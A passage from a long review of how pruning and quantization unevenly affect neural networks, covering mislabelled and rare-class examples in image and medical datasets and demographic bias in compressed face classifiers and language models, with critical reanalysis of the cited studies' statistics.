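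By the end of ordinary training, the probabilities for atypical and mislabelled images overlapped too much for D'souza and colleagues to tell the groups apart. They then trained with randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images. The probabilities for atypical images rose because the extra examples helped the network learn them, while those for mislabelled images stayed low because their labels were still wrong. The separation was clearest when they altered only the 20% of images that had the lowest probabilities at the time.

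Researchers could test PIEs the same way, by adding training photographs that resemble them. A photograph that stops being a PIE was probably rare, and one that remains a PIE is more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The test might separate these groups less cleanly than it did for D'souza and colleagues, because people tend to mislabel similar things, such as horses and donkeys, whereas D'souza and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random.

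Such labeling mistakes are common enough to matter. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels in ImageNet's test set. Five people then reviewed each one, and fewer than three of the five accepted the label for 2,916 photographs, or 5.83% of the whole test set. By comparison, the accuracy lost at 50% sparsity in the study by Hooker and colleagues amounts to about 405 photographs.

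When a compressed network changes its answer on a mislabelled photograph, the new answer may be an improvement. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images whose correct label they could establish, larger networks gave the original, wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected label less often. They compared networks of different designs, not pruned versions of one network, but if pruning has a similar effect, some of the changed answers counted as losses are corrections.

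### When forgetting helps

There is direct evidence that pruning can stop a network from learning wrong labels. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, pruned image classifiers in rounds, removing a fifth of the remaining weights each time and then retraining. They examined the effect on each training image, and grouped the images by a measure of how much influence they have on training:

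EL2N = √( Σ (pₖ − yₖ)² )

Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives class k early in training, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the score is 0.14 if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and 1.13 if it gives 0.2. Images with high scores cause large changes to the weights. They include useful difficult examples and mislabelled images.

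At the sparsity that gave the best test accuracy, the pruned networks usually fitted the training images at least as well as the intact network, and the fit improved most on the most influential images. This benefit came from the retraining, since the networks did equally well when Jin and colleagues ran the same training schedule without removing any weights. At very high sparsity, two of the CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training images less well than the intact network but still classified new images better. The fit again changed most on influential images.

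Jin and colleagues suspected that pruned networks were no longer learning wrong labels, so they randomized some of the labels in CIFAR-10. Pruning improved one network's test accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were randomized, and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The unpruned network had fitted the false labels almost as closely as the true ones, whereas the pruned network fitted the true ones much more closely than the false ones. Pruning acted as regularization, which is anything that keeps a network from learning the quirks of its training data.

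Jin and colleagues use these results to qualify the claims of Hooker and colleagues. They argue that pruning harms a group of examples only at fairly high sparsity, and that the harm comes from having fewer weights, since narrower networks that had never been pruned showed the same effect. Their argument about size is convincing, but the one about sparsity is weaker because they divided the training images into 20 large groups by influence. Severe damage to one class could easily go unnoticed in a group that large. They also measured training images, while PIEs are test images. Failing to learn a wrong label during training is useful, but a mistake on a correctly labelled test photograph is still harmful.

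### Hard classes

If rarity doesn't explain the uneven damage on ImageNet, the difficulty of the classes might. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, tested this on four image collections in which all classes are equally common. They trained 30 networks for each combination of network design and collection, and measured how far each class lay from overall accuracy:

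normalized balance = (class accuracy − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy

In these experiments, pruning half of the weights usually narrowed the accuracy gaps between weak and strong classes, but pruning 98% usually widened them, so that classes with below-average accuracy fell further behind. The widening was stronger in smaller networks. Heavy pruning can therefore hurt some classes more than others even when none of them is rare.

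Part of the widening comes from measuring the gaps relative to overall accuracy. In an example from Good and colleagues, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while a class stays 10 points below it, and the relative gap grows by a third. The relative measure can't be the only cause, because removing weights at random also lowered accuracy but did not widen the gaps.

Zhang's results on 100 ImageNet classes also suggest that difficulty matters. Of the explanations earlier researchers had proposed, gradient norm best predicted a class's loss. It measures how strongly the network's remaining errors on that class would change its weights if training continued. Its correlation with the loss was only 0.37 at 90% Wanda sparsity. The number of training photographs was a weaker predictor, but it varies little between ImageNet classes. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) fitted a regression to many pruned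 networks and found lower accuracy both for visually complex classes and for classes with few examples.

### PIEs in text and in mammograms

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the PIE procedure on text. They trained 9,840 networks to judge film reviews, sort documents by topic and decide whether one sentence follows from another, using eight pruning methods and 30 random starts per setting. The networks were either BERT, a language model from 2018, or BiLSTM, an older and smaller design.

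PIEs appeared in both common and rare classes, and tended to be longer texts with more difficult words. Intact networks were also less accurate on them. PIEs made up as much as 80–100% of the training texts with the highest influence scores for BERT, and up to 70% for BiLSTM. These results are more consistent with PIEs being difficult texts than with their belonging to rare classes. But Tropeano and colleagues also chose their PIEs by comparing separately trained networks, so part of the pattern probably comes from texts on which networks would disagree even without compression.

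Comparing a network with its own quantized copy avoids that problem, since nothing is retrained. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) did this for four types of network that classified growths in 384 mammograms as malignant or benign. They picked out the images whose output probabilities shifted most after 8-bit quantization. One compressed network, a ResNet-50, classified 30.1% of these correctly, compared with 70.8% of the others.

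The intact ResNet-50 got 70.1% of these images right, not much below its 74.3% on the images whose outputs barely moved. Before quantization, two of the other three networks were at least as accurate on the affected images as on the least affected ones, while the fourth scored 52.4% on the affected images and 76.9% on the least affected. The groups are small, with 56 to 211 predictions per network. Kotla and Gomez's method also leaves out close calls, where the answer changes although the probabilities hardly move. PIEs include many close calls, which may be much of the reason they look so hard.

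## Do rare classes lose more than common ones?

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 can't show whether rare classes lose more than common ones, because their classes are about the same size. Medical image collections are better suited, since they may hold tens of thousands of images of healthy chests and fewer than a hundred examples of some conditions. In the two main studies of such collections, networks generally failed on rare diseases at a lower sparsity than on common ones. But the score that both studies use exaggerates the pattern, and quite a few diseases don't follow it.

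### Chest X-rays

*How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses two public collections of chest X-rays. The NIH collection has 112,120 images and 20 labels, and MIMIC has 257,018 images and 19 labels. An X-ray can have several labels because a patient can have several conditions. Holste and colleagues took five rare conditions from radiologists' written reports and added them to the existing labels.

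| Label | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 44,625 | 8,015 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 12,739 | 5,159 |
| Emphysema | 1,327 | 917 |
| Hernia | 130 | 62 |
| Pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs) | 88 | 143 |

They trained 30 networks on each collection and pruned each by magnitude, in steps of 5% up to 95% sparsity, without retraining. They scored the networks by average precision, the same ranking measure Khalid and colleagues use. The mean score over all labels first fell significantly at 65% sparsity on the NIH collection and at 60% on MIMIC.

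For each disease, Holste and colleagues then calculated the relative change in average precision (AP) at each sparsity and took the median over the 30 networks:

relative change = (AP′ − AP) / AP

For each disease, they recorded the lowest sparsity at which it had lost 20% of its score, here called its failure point. They compared failure points with frequency using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the diseases in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

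| Correlation of training frequency with | NIH | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure point | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Relative change at 95% sparsity | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Scores for common diseases tended to hold up under more pruning, and more of each score remained when almost all the weights were removed. All four correlations are statistically significant.

### A score with a floor

Some of this correlation would appear even if pruning did equal damage to the network's ability to predict each label. A random ranking scores about 38% on "No Finding" but only 0.3% on hernia. Suppose the intact network scores 60% on "No Finding" and 20% on hernia, and pruning reduces it to random ranking. The network has lost all its ability to predict both labels, but it loses 37% of its score on "No Finding" and 99% of its score on hernia.

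The correlations at 95% sparsity are therefore weak evidence. A network that has lost 95% of its weights without retraining probably ranks almost at random, and common labels would then score higher than rare ones whatever the network had learned about them.

The failure points are more informative, though the floor affects them too. In the same example, a 20% loss on "No Finding" is 12 points, more than half of the network's 22 points above the floor. A 20% loss on hernia is 4 points, about a fifth of what it had. Common labels must therefore lose a much larger share of their performance above the floor before they count as failing. The distortion is probably larger on MIMIC, where nine of the 19 labels appear on more than a tenth of the test images, against four of 20 on NIH. This may partly explain why the correlation is so much higher on MIMIC.

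Subtracting the floor from both scores first, as in chance correction for multiple-choice questions, would remove most of this distortion. Recalculating the correlation with only the less common labels, whose floors are all close to zero, would be another check.

### Diseases that occur together

A disease's decline also depends on which other diseases it appears with. For every pair of diseases in the NIH collection, Holste and colleagues measured how differently the two scores fell as sparsity increased. Pairs with very different frequencies declined less alike (a correlation of 0.64), and pairs that often occur in the same X-ray declined more alike (−0.47). They combined the two effects in a regression:

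dissimilarity = 0.27 + 0.21·D − 0.05·C − 0.31·D·C

D is the difference between the logarithms of the two diseases' frequencies. Their overlap is the number of X-rays with both diseases divided by the number with at least one, and C is the fourth root of that overlap. If the two diseases never occur together, C is 0 and each unit of D adds 0.21 to the dissimilarity. With an overlap of only about 2%, C is 0.37 and each unit of D adds about 0.10, roughly half as much.

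Emphysema and pneumomediastinum have that degree of overlap. Emphysema is about 15 times as common in the training images, and Holste and colleagues expected a dissimilarity of about 0.58 from frequency alone. The actual figure was 0.18, possibly because the network recognizes the rarer disease partly through features it learned from the more common one. But the scores of two labels that share test images will also tend to fall together, and the measure doesn't show whether the rarer disease did better than expected or the more common one did worse. The regression's p-value of 0.005 is also too low, because its 190 pairs come from only 20 diseases.

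### What the radiologists saw

Holste and colleagues also looked for PIEs, the images on which intact and pruned networks disagree. They compared how the two sets of networks ranked the 20 labels for each X-ray, and picked the 5% of X-rays with the least agreement at 90% sparsity. The five rarest labels were 3 to 15 times as common among these images as among the others, and X-rays with four or more conditions were 3.2 times as common. Nobody had shown that PIEs among ImageNet photographs were linked to rarity in the training data.

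Six radiologists then each examined 40 X-rays, half of them PIEs. They fully agreed with the labels on 55% of the PIEs and 57.5% of the other images, a difference of three X-rays out of 120. On five-point scales, they rated the PIEs lower for image quality (3.6 against 3.8) and higher for difficulty (2.5 against 2.05). None of these differences is statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents all three as findings.

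The radiologists fully agreed with the labels on only slightly more than half of the X-rays in each group. Hernia has 62 test images, so even a few wrong labels could noticeably change its score.

### Four ways of pruning

Magnitude pruning without retraining is a crude method, and another method might have preserved more of the network's performance on rare diseases. Khalid and colleagues tested four methods at up to 95% sparsity, with three training runs for each setting. Their study is only partly independent of the first, since it used the same NIH collection, the same split into training and test images, and, for one of its two networks, the same design. The other network, DenseNet-121, has about a third as many weights.

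Their second collection, which was new, has photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. The most common class, ordinary moles, has 10,944 training images, and the rarest, a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, has 203. The most common class is 54 times as large as the rarest, compared with 507 times in the X-ray collection.

Two of the methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients, which measure how the training loss L would change if a weight changed slightly. SNIP's score for a weight w is:

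score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if each weight were zero, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. GraSP is designed to keep the weights that the network needs to continue learning quickly.

| Method | Weights removed | Mean score as sparsity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The smallest | Holds up well, then collapses at high sparsity |
| SNIP | Those with the least estimated effect on the loss | Declines most gradually |
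| GraSP | Those that matter least for further learning | Drops at once, then declines slowly |
| Random | Any | Collapses at low sparsity |

More common classes generally had later failure points with all four methods, in both collections and both network designs, though the strength of the correlation varied by method. SNIP preserved individual classes best and improved the scores of some at low and moderate sparsity. Khalid and colleagues conclude that pruning in general, rather than any particular method, causes the loss of rare classes.

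The random-pruning result adds little support to that conclusion. Random pruning ruined performance on common and rare classes alike, and the floor in average precision would produce a correlation with frequency in a ruined network anyway.

Differences in training also make the methods hard to compare. SNIP and GraSP remove weights before the network learns the medical task, so it learns every disease with the weights that remain. Magnitude pruning normally removes weights after the network has learned the task. Khalid and colleagues write that they gave all the pruned networks the same further training, but the magnitude and random pruning results look like those of networks that had none. A network that loses a small share of its weights at random should recover most of its accuracy with further training, but the accuracy of their randomly pruned networks stayed low. If the magnitude and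 random pruning networks had no further training, SNIP's advantage may come from the training rather than its choice of weights.

With only three runs, noise is another problem. The failure point is the first sparsity at which the loss reaches 20%, so a class with noisy scores tends to reach it early by chance, and rare classes have the noisiest scores. The skin collection also has too few classes for a precise estimate. With eight classes, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

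Khalid and colleagues also tested whether pruning changed which parts of an image most influenced a network's answer. They used Grad-CAM, which shows these parts in a heat map, and measured how much the maps from the intact and pruned networks overlapped. The overlap depended mainly on the pruning method and showed no consistent relationship with class frequency. But they calculated it on only 500 test images from each collection, chosen to keep the original class frequencies. About 0.3% of the X-rays show a hernia, so the result for hernia, their example of a rare disease, must rest on one or two images.

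### Rare or just difficult?

A rare class is often also a difficult one, because the network has trained on few examples of it. This makes it hard to tell whether pruning harms a class because it is rare or because it is difficult. Good and colleagues found that heavy pruning widens the gap between weak and strong classes even when all classes have the same number of images. The gap widened more on harder tasks, for example more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. Light pruning usually narrowed the gap and often raised overall accuracy.

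If heavy pruning does most harm to classes the network already recognized poorly, rare classes will lose more accuracy even if rarity has no effect of its own, because they tend to be among those classes. The correlations in the X-ray studies can't separate the effect of rarity from that of poor initial recognition, because neither study compares rare and common diseases that the unpruned network recognized equally well.

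In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini adjusted for starting accuracy in a regression covering 120,906 networks and 949,298 class accuracies from standard image collections. With starting accuracy and other factors equal, a class whose share of the training data was one percentage point smaller was 1.24 points less accurate after pruning. Accuracy was also 2.4 points lower for each additional bit of entropy, a measure of visual complexity based on how varied the pixel values in a class's images are.

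This is evidence that frequency matters separately from difficulty, but the estimated effect is small. One of the unbalanced collections has 62 classes of handwritten characters, so the average class has 1.6% of the data. Even a class with almost no examples would be only 1.6 percentage points below that average, which corresponds to a loss of about 2 points of accuracy. The regression also applies the same penalty at every sparsity, including zero, where there should be none, so it can't show whether rare classes fall further behind as pruning gets heavier.

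Difficulty also varies within a class. Paganini pruned a digit classifier to about 98.6% sparsity, which lowered its average accuracy from about 97% to 78%. On one writer's digits, accuracy fell from 100% to 47.7%. Accuracy generally fell further for people with more slanted handwriting, although the ten digits were about equally common in the training data. Each writer had contributed only 34 to 134 digits, and this one was the most striking case among many, so chance probably accounts for some of the drop.

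A cleaner experiment would make the same class common in one training set and rare in another, and then prune both networks. Researchers make artificially unbalanced versions of CIFAR and ImageNet that could be used for this. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) used three such datasets and found that pruning improved accuracy and generally narrowed the gap between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth. The pruning was part of contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same picture in similar ways. The result is therefore weak evidence about shrinking a finished network, but it shows that removing weights does not always hurt rare classes. Some of the harm may also come from how the pruning is done, as Biswas (2026) argues in *Input-Layer Starvation*.

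### Peptides in a nanopore

In at least one unbalanced dataset, rare classes don't seem to have lost more than common ones. In *Deep Learning-Driven Peptide Classification in Biological Nanopores*, Hoßbach, Tovey and colleagues (2025) trained three types of network to identify 42 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. When a peptide enters a tiny pore in a membrane, it partly blocks the electric current flowing through the pore. They turned about 374,000 of these interruptions into images for the networks to classify.

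Hoßbach and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy in networks that classify 42 peptides. Micro accuracy is the aggregate accuracy, so common peptides dominate it. Macro accuracy is the average of the 42 class accuracies, so each peptide counts equally. If rare peptides lost more accuracy than common ones, macro accuracy would fall faster than micro accuracy. As they pruned the networks by magnitude, the two measures changed in the same way. ResNet18, the most robust of the three designs, kept its accuracy up to 50% sparsity.

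They conclude that the damage doesn't depend on the class, which is more than two averages can show. The difference between the two losses is:

micro loss − macro loss = Σ (class's share of the test set − 1/42) × class's loss

This sum is zero if every peptide loses the same amount, but also if half of the peptides lose 20 points and the other half lose nothing, provided both halves have the same average share of the test set. The result is evidence against a link between frequency and the amount lost, but some peptides could still have lost far more than others.

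Quantization gave a less clear result. Storing ResNet18 at 8 bits lowered one average by 1.2 points and the other by 2.0, but two tables in the study give these averages opposite labels, so it's uncertain whether the common or the rare peptides lost more.

The peptide collection differs from the X-rays in several ways that could explain why it doesn't show the same pattern. It has about 6,000 training images per peptide on average, whereas some of the diseases have around a hundred. The intact ResNet18 also had almost identical micro and macro accuracy, 82.2% and 82.1%, so rare peptides were not harder for it on average. It mostly confused peptides of the same length, which block the current to a similar degree. If pruning mainly hurts classes that the network already classifies poorly, rare peptides would not be expected to lose more than common ones.

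The difference between the studies may come as much from the choice of score as from the data. Random guessing among 42 peptides has an accuracy of about 2.4% on each one, however common it is, but the average precision of random guessing is higher for common classes than for rare ones. Scoring the X-ray networks by the share of each disease's cases they detect at a fixed false-alarm rate would show how much of the difference comes from the score.

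Nearly all of this evidence concerns pruning. *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how quantization to very few bits affects rare classes. *CropCop* (2026) quantized a classifier for 120 plant-health classes, and the quantized version lost the most accuracy on a small number of them. Its mean accuracy on the fruit classes fell from 85.9% to 79.0% (the interval for the change is −12.4 to −1.7 points). But several of the 120 classes have only 7 to 30 test images, so it's hard to tell which classes really lost the most.

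### How often the pattern fails

The rank correlations are easier to judge as the share of disease pairs in which the rarer disease fails first. If frequency and failure point follow a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation of 0.61 in the NIH collection implies a share of about 72%, compared with 50% by chance. The more common disease would fail first in about 54 of the 190 possible pairs. On MIMIC, the correlation of 0.93 implies a share of about 89%, and the more common disease would fail first in about 20 of 171 pairs.

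The NIH figure is imprecise because it rests on only 20 diseases. The data are compatible with correlations from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the chance of winning the bet could be anywhere from 57% to 82%. Khalid and colleagues also report that individual classes depart from the trend. Both collections probably have more exceptions than the results show, because the floor in average precision makes common diseases look more robust than they are.

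## Do the losses fall on particular groups of people?

Uneven loss becomes a matter of fairness when the inputs are photographs of people or questions about them. Heavy pruning has reduced the accuracy of face classifiers more for some groups than for others, but the smallest groups don't always lose the most. In language models, quantization changes many individual answers about men, women and other groups, but the changes go in both directions and often cancel out.

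### Hair colour, sex and age

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) returned to the CelebA portraits and the task of detecting blond hair. CelebA also labels whether each person is male and whether they are young, so they could compare errors by sex and age. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%.

They pruned networks to between 30% and 99% sparsity. The table shows error rates in the intact networks and at 95% sparsity, averaged over ten networks.

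| Group | All errors (%) | Non-blond people labelled blond (%) | Blond people missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30 → 6.61 | 2.73 → 3.08 | 22.03 → 29.57 |
| Men | 2.37 → 2.95 | 0.93 → 1.39 | 62.65 → 67.92 |
| Women | 7.15 → 8.92 | 4.12 → 4.39 | 19.09 → 26.78 |
| Younger people | 5.17 → 6.23 | 2.59 → 2.67 | 21.35 → 28.57 |
| Older people | 5.73 → 7.78 | 3.18 → 4.32 | 24.47 → 33.13 |
| Younger men | 2.28 → 2.47 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 60.45 → 66.02 |
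| Older men | 2.50 → 3.73 | 1.12 → 2.25 | 66.87 → 71.53 |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the middle column. The share of non-blond men labelled blond rose by half, while the share of non-blond women labelled blond rose by 6%. They link this to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. That link is doubtful because the errors affect non-blond men, who are common. The error rates imply that men appear in about 39% of the test photographs and that only about 2.3% of those men are blond. The absolute increases are also small, at 0.46 percentage points for men and 0.27 for women.

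The last column is a more direct test of rarity. The intact networks missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women. Pruning raised these error rates by 5.3 points for men and 7.7 for women, so women had the larger absolute loss. Retention was lower for men, however, as the networks kept 86% of their accuracy on blond men and 90% on blond women. The test set has only about 180 blond men, so 5.3 points is fewer than ten photographs.

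Age made a clearer difference than sex. The overall error rate rose by about 25% for both men and women, but by 36% for older people and 21% for younger people. The age gap was wider among men, at 49% for older men and 8% for younger men, mainly because pruning doubled the number of non-blond older men labelled as blond. Grey hair may be part of the reason, as it looks more like blond hair than brown or black hair does. The published columns for younger and older women repeat the figures for everyone in those age groups, apparently by mistake, so it's unclear whether the same happened to women.

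Hooker and colleagues plot the changes at the other sparsities but don't list the numbers. They conclude that compression hurt underrepresented groups more at every level, and that this disparity grew as they pruned more. It was hard to see in overall accuracy, which was 94.73% for the intact networks, 94.81% at 50% sparsity, 94.07% at 90% and 90.98% at 99%.

### The largest and smallest ethnic groups

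UTKFace is a collection of over 20,000 face photographs in five ethnic categories: White (42%), Black (19%), Asian (15%), Indian (15%) and "Others" (7%). Tran and colleagues trained networks to sort the photographs into these categories, then pruned them by removing the smallest weights. Accuracy on the White group held steady and even rose under heavy pruning, while accuracy on "Others", already much lower, fell sharply.

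The groups compared in this experiment are also the labels the network predicts. If a compressed network defaults to the most common label, White, when it is uncertain, it will label more people White. That raises accuracy on White faces and lowers it on every other group, even if the network has become worse at telling any two groups apart. The "Others" group is also a mixture of people who don't fit the remaining categories, so it would probably be hard to recognize even if it were large.

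In another experiment, Tran and colleagues again had a small network predict ethnicity, but they compared its accuracy across age groups, so the groups were not the labels being predicted. Without any attempt to make the network fairer, the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed from 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%, while overall accuracy stayed near 55%. The results don't include the gap in the intact network.

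Unequal losses also appeared between groups of similar size. The UTKFace dataset has roughly as many women as men, but when Tran and colleagues trained a larger network to predict sex, the gap between its accuracy for women and for men grew as they pruned it.

### Wrong answers and stereotyped answers

A compressed model can harm a group by making more mistakes about its members, or by relying more on stereotypes about them. These harms need different measurements. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, concentrated on stereotyping, using a measure called bias amplification:

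bias amplification = (group's share of the people the network says have a trait) − (group's share of the people who really have it)

Bias amplification is measured for the group that has the trait more often than its size would predict. If women are 80% of the people with wavy hair but 85% of those the network labels wavy-haired, the bias amplification is 0.05. The network is exaggerating a real difference, perhaps by using a person's sex as a clue to their hair.

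Iofinova and colleagues trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA traits at once and measured bias with respect to sex, youth, weight and pale skin. Pruning added no substantial bias up to 90% sparsity, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 90.4% to 91.0%. Bias increased a little between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly above 95%. Average accuracy was still 91.1% at 99.5% sparsity, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in bias.

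These networks kept their accuracy better than the earlier hair-colour networks, which had lost some by 90% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues attribute this to longer training and a better pruning rule, which compares weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. Training on many traits also mattered. When they trained a network on a single trait, its bias was already high before pruning and hardly changed afterwards. For "oval face", bias amplification with respect to sex was 0.15 in the unpruned single-trait network and 0.04 in the one trained on all 40 traits.

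None of this rules out the uneven errors that Hooker and colleagues found, since bias amplification doesn't measure accuracy. By calculation from their error rates, women are 93.2% of the blond people in the test photographs and 94.6% of the people the intact networks labelled blond, a bias amplification of 0.014. At 95% sparsity, women's share of the blond labels fell to 93.2%, the same as their share of the blond people. Pruning therefore removed the amplification, although it made the networks worse at recognizing blond people of both sexes. The women's share fell because the networks missed more blond women and labelled more non-blond men as blond.

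### Answers that flip while the average stands still

Most research on bias in compressed language models concerns stereotypes. One widely used test, BBQ, describes a situation with two people and asks which of them did something. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

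Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on BBQ and 12 other sets of questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11.4% of the average bias scores had changed significantly, and they were about as likely to fall as to rise. Even where the average showed no significant change, 13–14% of individual answers flipped on two of the sets, including BBQ, and 21% flipped on a set with longer conversations.

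The best predictor of a flip was the model's uncertainty before quantization:

uncertainty = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

Here pₖ is the probability of option k and K is the number of options. The result is 0 if the model gives one option all the probability and 1 if it gives every option the same probability. Answers that scored above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers then flipped.

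BBQ scores clustered around 0.63, which is what a model gets when it divides its probability evenly between two of three options. The models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined", so their choice between the two people was nearly random. A very small change in the weights can reverse such a choice without making the model more or less prejudiced. The 21% figure has a different weakness, because it depends on an automatic judge of harmful text. On two of the other open-ended tests, only 40–55% of the changes flagged by this judge were real.

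On BBQ, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in a quantized model with 14 billion weights, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in one with 0.5 billion. Hua and colleagues describe this as a range within the same model, but the figures come from two models and are extremes chosen from many combinations of model, method and group. Across all the models, biased answers fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men.

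Only about 2% of the average bias scores changed significantly with 8-bit quantization, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Wu and colleagues tested compressed models on WinoBias, in which a model has to work out which worker a "he" or "she" refers to. Quantizing an 8-billion-weight Llama model to 3 bits raised its preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points on male items and lowered it by about 4 on female items, while the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the layers had a similar effect, with shifts of about +7 and −9 points.

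It's uncertain whether shifts of this size are real. When Wu and colleagues pruned the same model in the 2:4 pattern, the overall change on WinoBias was −2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −9.1 to +4.2. An estimate based on only the male or only the female items would normally be even less precise. The intervals for single occupations are much wider. The preference for stereotyped answers about secretaries fell by 53.1 points, with an interval from −77.7 to −14.1. That interval excludes zero, but Wu and colleagues picked out this occupation because its shift was large, so chance has probably exaggerated the shift, as it may have done with the rise on Down's syndrome questions.

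Counting changes in only one direction can also be misleading. According to Ferrara's summary of *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), models quantized to 3 bits gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the BBQ questions they had answered without bias before quantization. That could be a serious decline, but the figure doesn't show how many stereotyped answers became unbiased. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* recommends repeating each test with several random seeds to separate lasting changes from chance.

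### Passing the test and stereotyping anyway

Multiple-choice tests may not show how a model behaves in conversation. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Scores on the standard checks hardly changed. The model refused about 98% of harmful requests at every level and got about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions right.

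Ferrara also gave the compressed versions 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, designed to allow a stereotyped answer without asking for one. In one, a landlord mentions that some tenants behind on rent are college students and some are middle-aged. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer contained a stereotype.

| Bits per weight | BBQ questions right (%) | Stereotyped open answers, Claude as judge (%) | Stereotyped open answers, Qwen as judge (%) |
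|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5.2 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 4.2 |
| 2.8 | 97.4 | 26.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 96.8 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Claude judged that roughly a quarter of the open answers contained stereotypes, even though the model did very well on the multiple-choice test. This is good evidence that the standard checks miss something. But Ferrara didn't give the open-ended requests to the 16-bit model, which might stereotype just as often, so the results aren't evidence that compression caused the stereotypes.

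Whether stereotyping increased with further compression depends on which model judged the outputs. Claude's figures barely change, while those from a smaller Qwen model nearly double. The Qwen judge is less reliable, because it belongs to the same family as the model under test and its judgments were uncorrelated with those of the two outside judges in a smaller comparison. In five other model families, the changes between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were all within the margin of error. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, therefore calls the claim that more compression means more bias less certain.

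The strongest evidence of an increase comes from another test, in which models continue a biased text. Claude judged 13.5% of the continuations biased at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. With about 960 continuations at each level, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the rate also rose when Qwen was the judge. Ferrara found a still higher rate of 37.6% at the lowest precision, but that version came from a separately built model, so the further rise may not be due to compression.

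### When compression leaves fairness alone or improves it

Many comparisons show no harm. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured stereotypes, fairness, toxicity and sentiment in four models under seven kinds of quantization. The 8-bit versions were usually about as biased as the original models. Even with stronger quantization, differences between groups mostly stayed the same. On WinoBias, for example, the accuracy gap between male and female items generally changed by less than 3 points.

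Marcuzzi and colleagues asked a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to continue passages about different groups of people. An automatic scorer rated 56.5% of the uncompressed model's continuations toxic, but only 19.4% of those from a 3-bit version. The drop was similar for all the groups, so the differences between them hardly changed.

Some apparent improvements are signs of damage. Several tests give a model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and count how often it assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. A score of 50% is ideal, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, this score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at 3 bits, but its accuracy on general exam questions also fell, from 63.1% to 42.6%. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization made both kinds of sentence less likely.

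The same 3-bit Llama model gave more stereotyped answers when it had to write them out. Its bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0, where 0 is ideal. The 3-bit Qwen model's score stayed at 2.2, so 3-bit quantization doesn't always raise this score. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantization slightly increases stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, mostly when the quantization is aggressive.

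Small tests can make quantization look either helpful or harmful. Marcuzzi and colleagues had models predict people's incomes in a test with 200 prompts, and measured how much more often each model gave one sex the favourable prediction. The gap was 6.1 points for the intact Llama model, 0.2 for a 4-bit version and 13.8 for an 8-bit version made with the same method. The 8-bit version's larger gap is hard to attribute to lost precision, because that version is much closer to the intact model than the 4-bit version is.

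Earlier research was equally mixed. Wu and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. Gonçalves and Strubell found that quantization reduced stereotype scores, while Ramesh and colleagues found that it made models less fair on practical tasks. Hua and colleagues suggest that such contradictions are to be expected if the changes are spread around zero and each study samples a few of them.

### Small groups and uncertain answers

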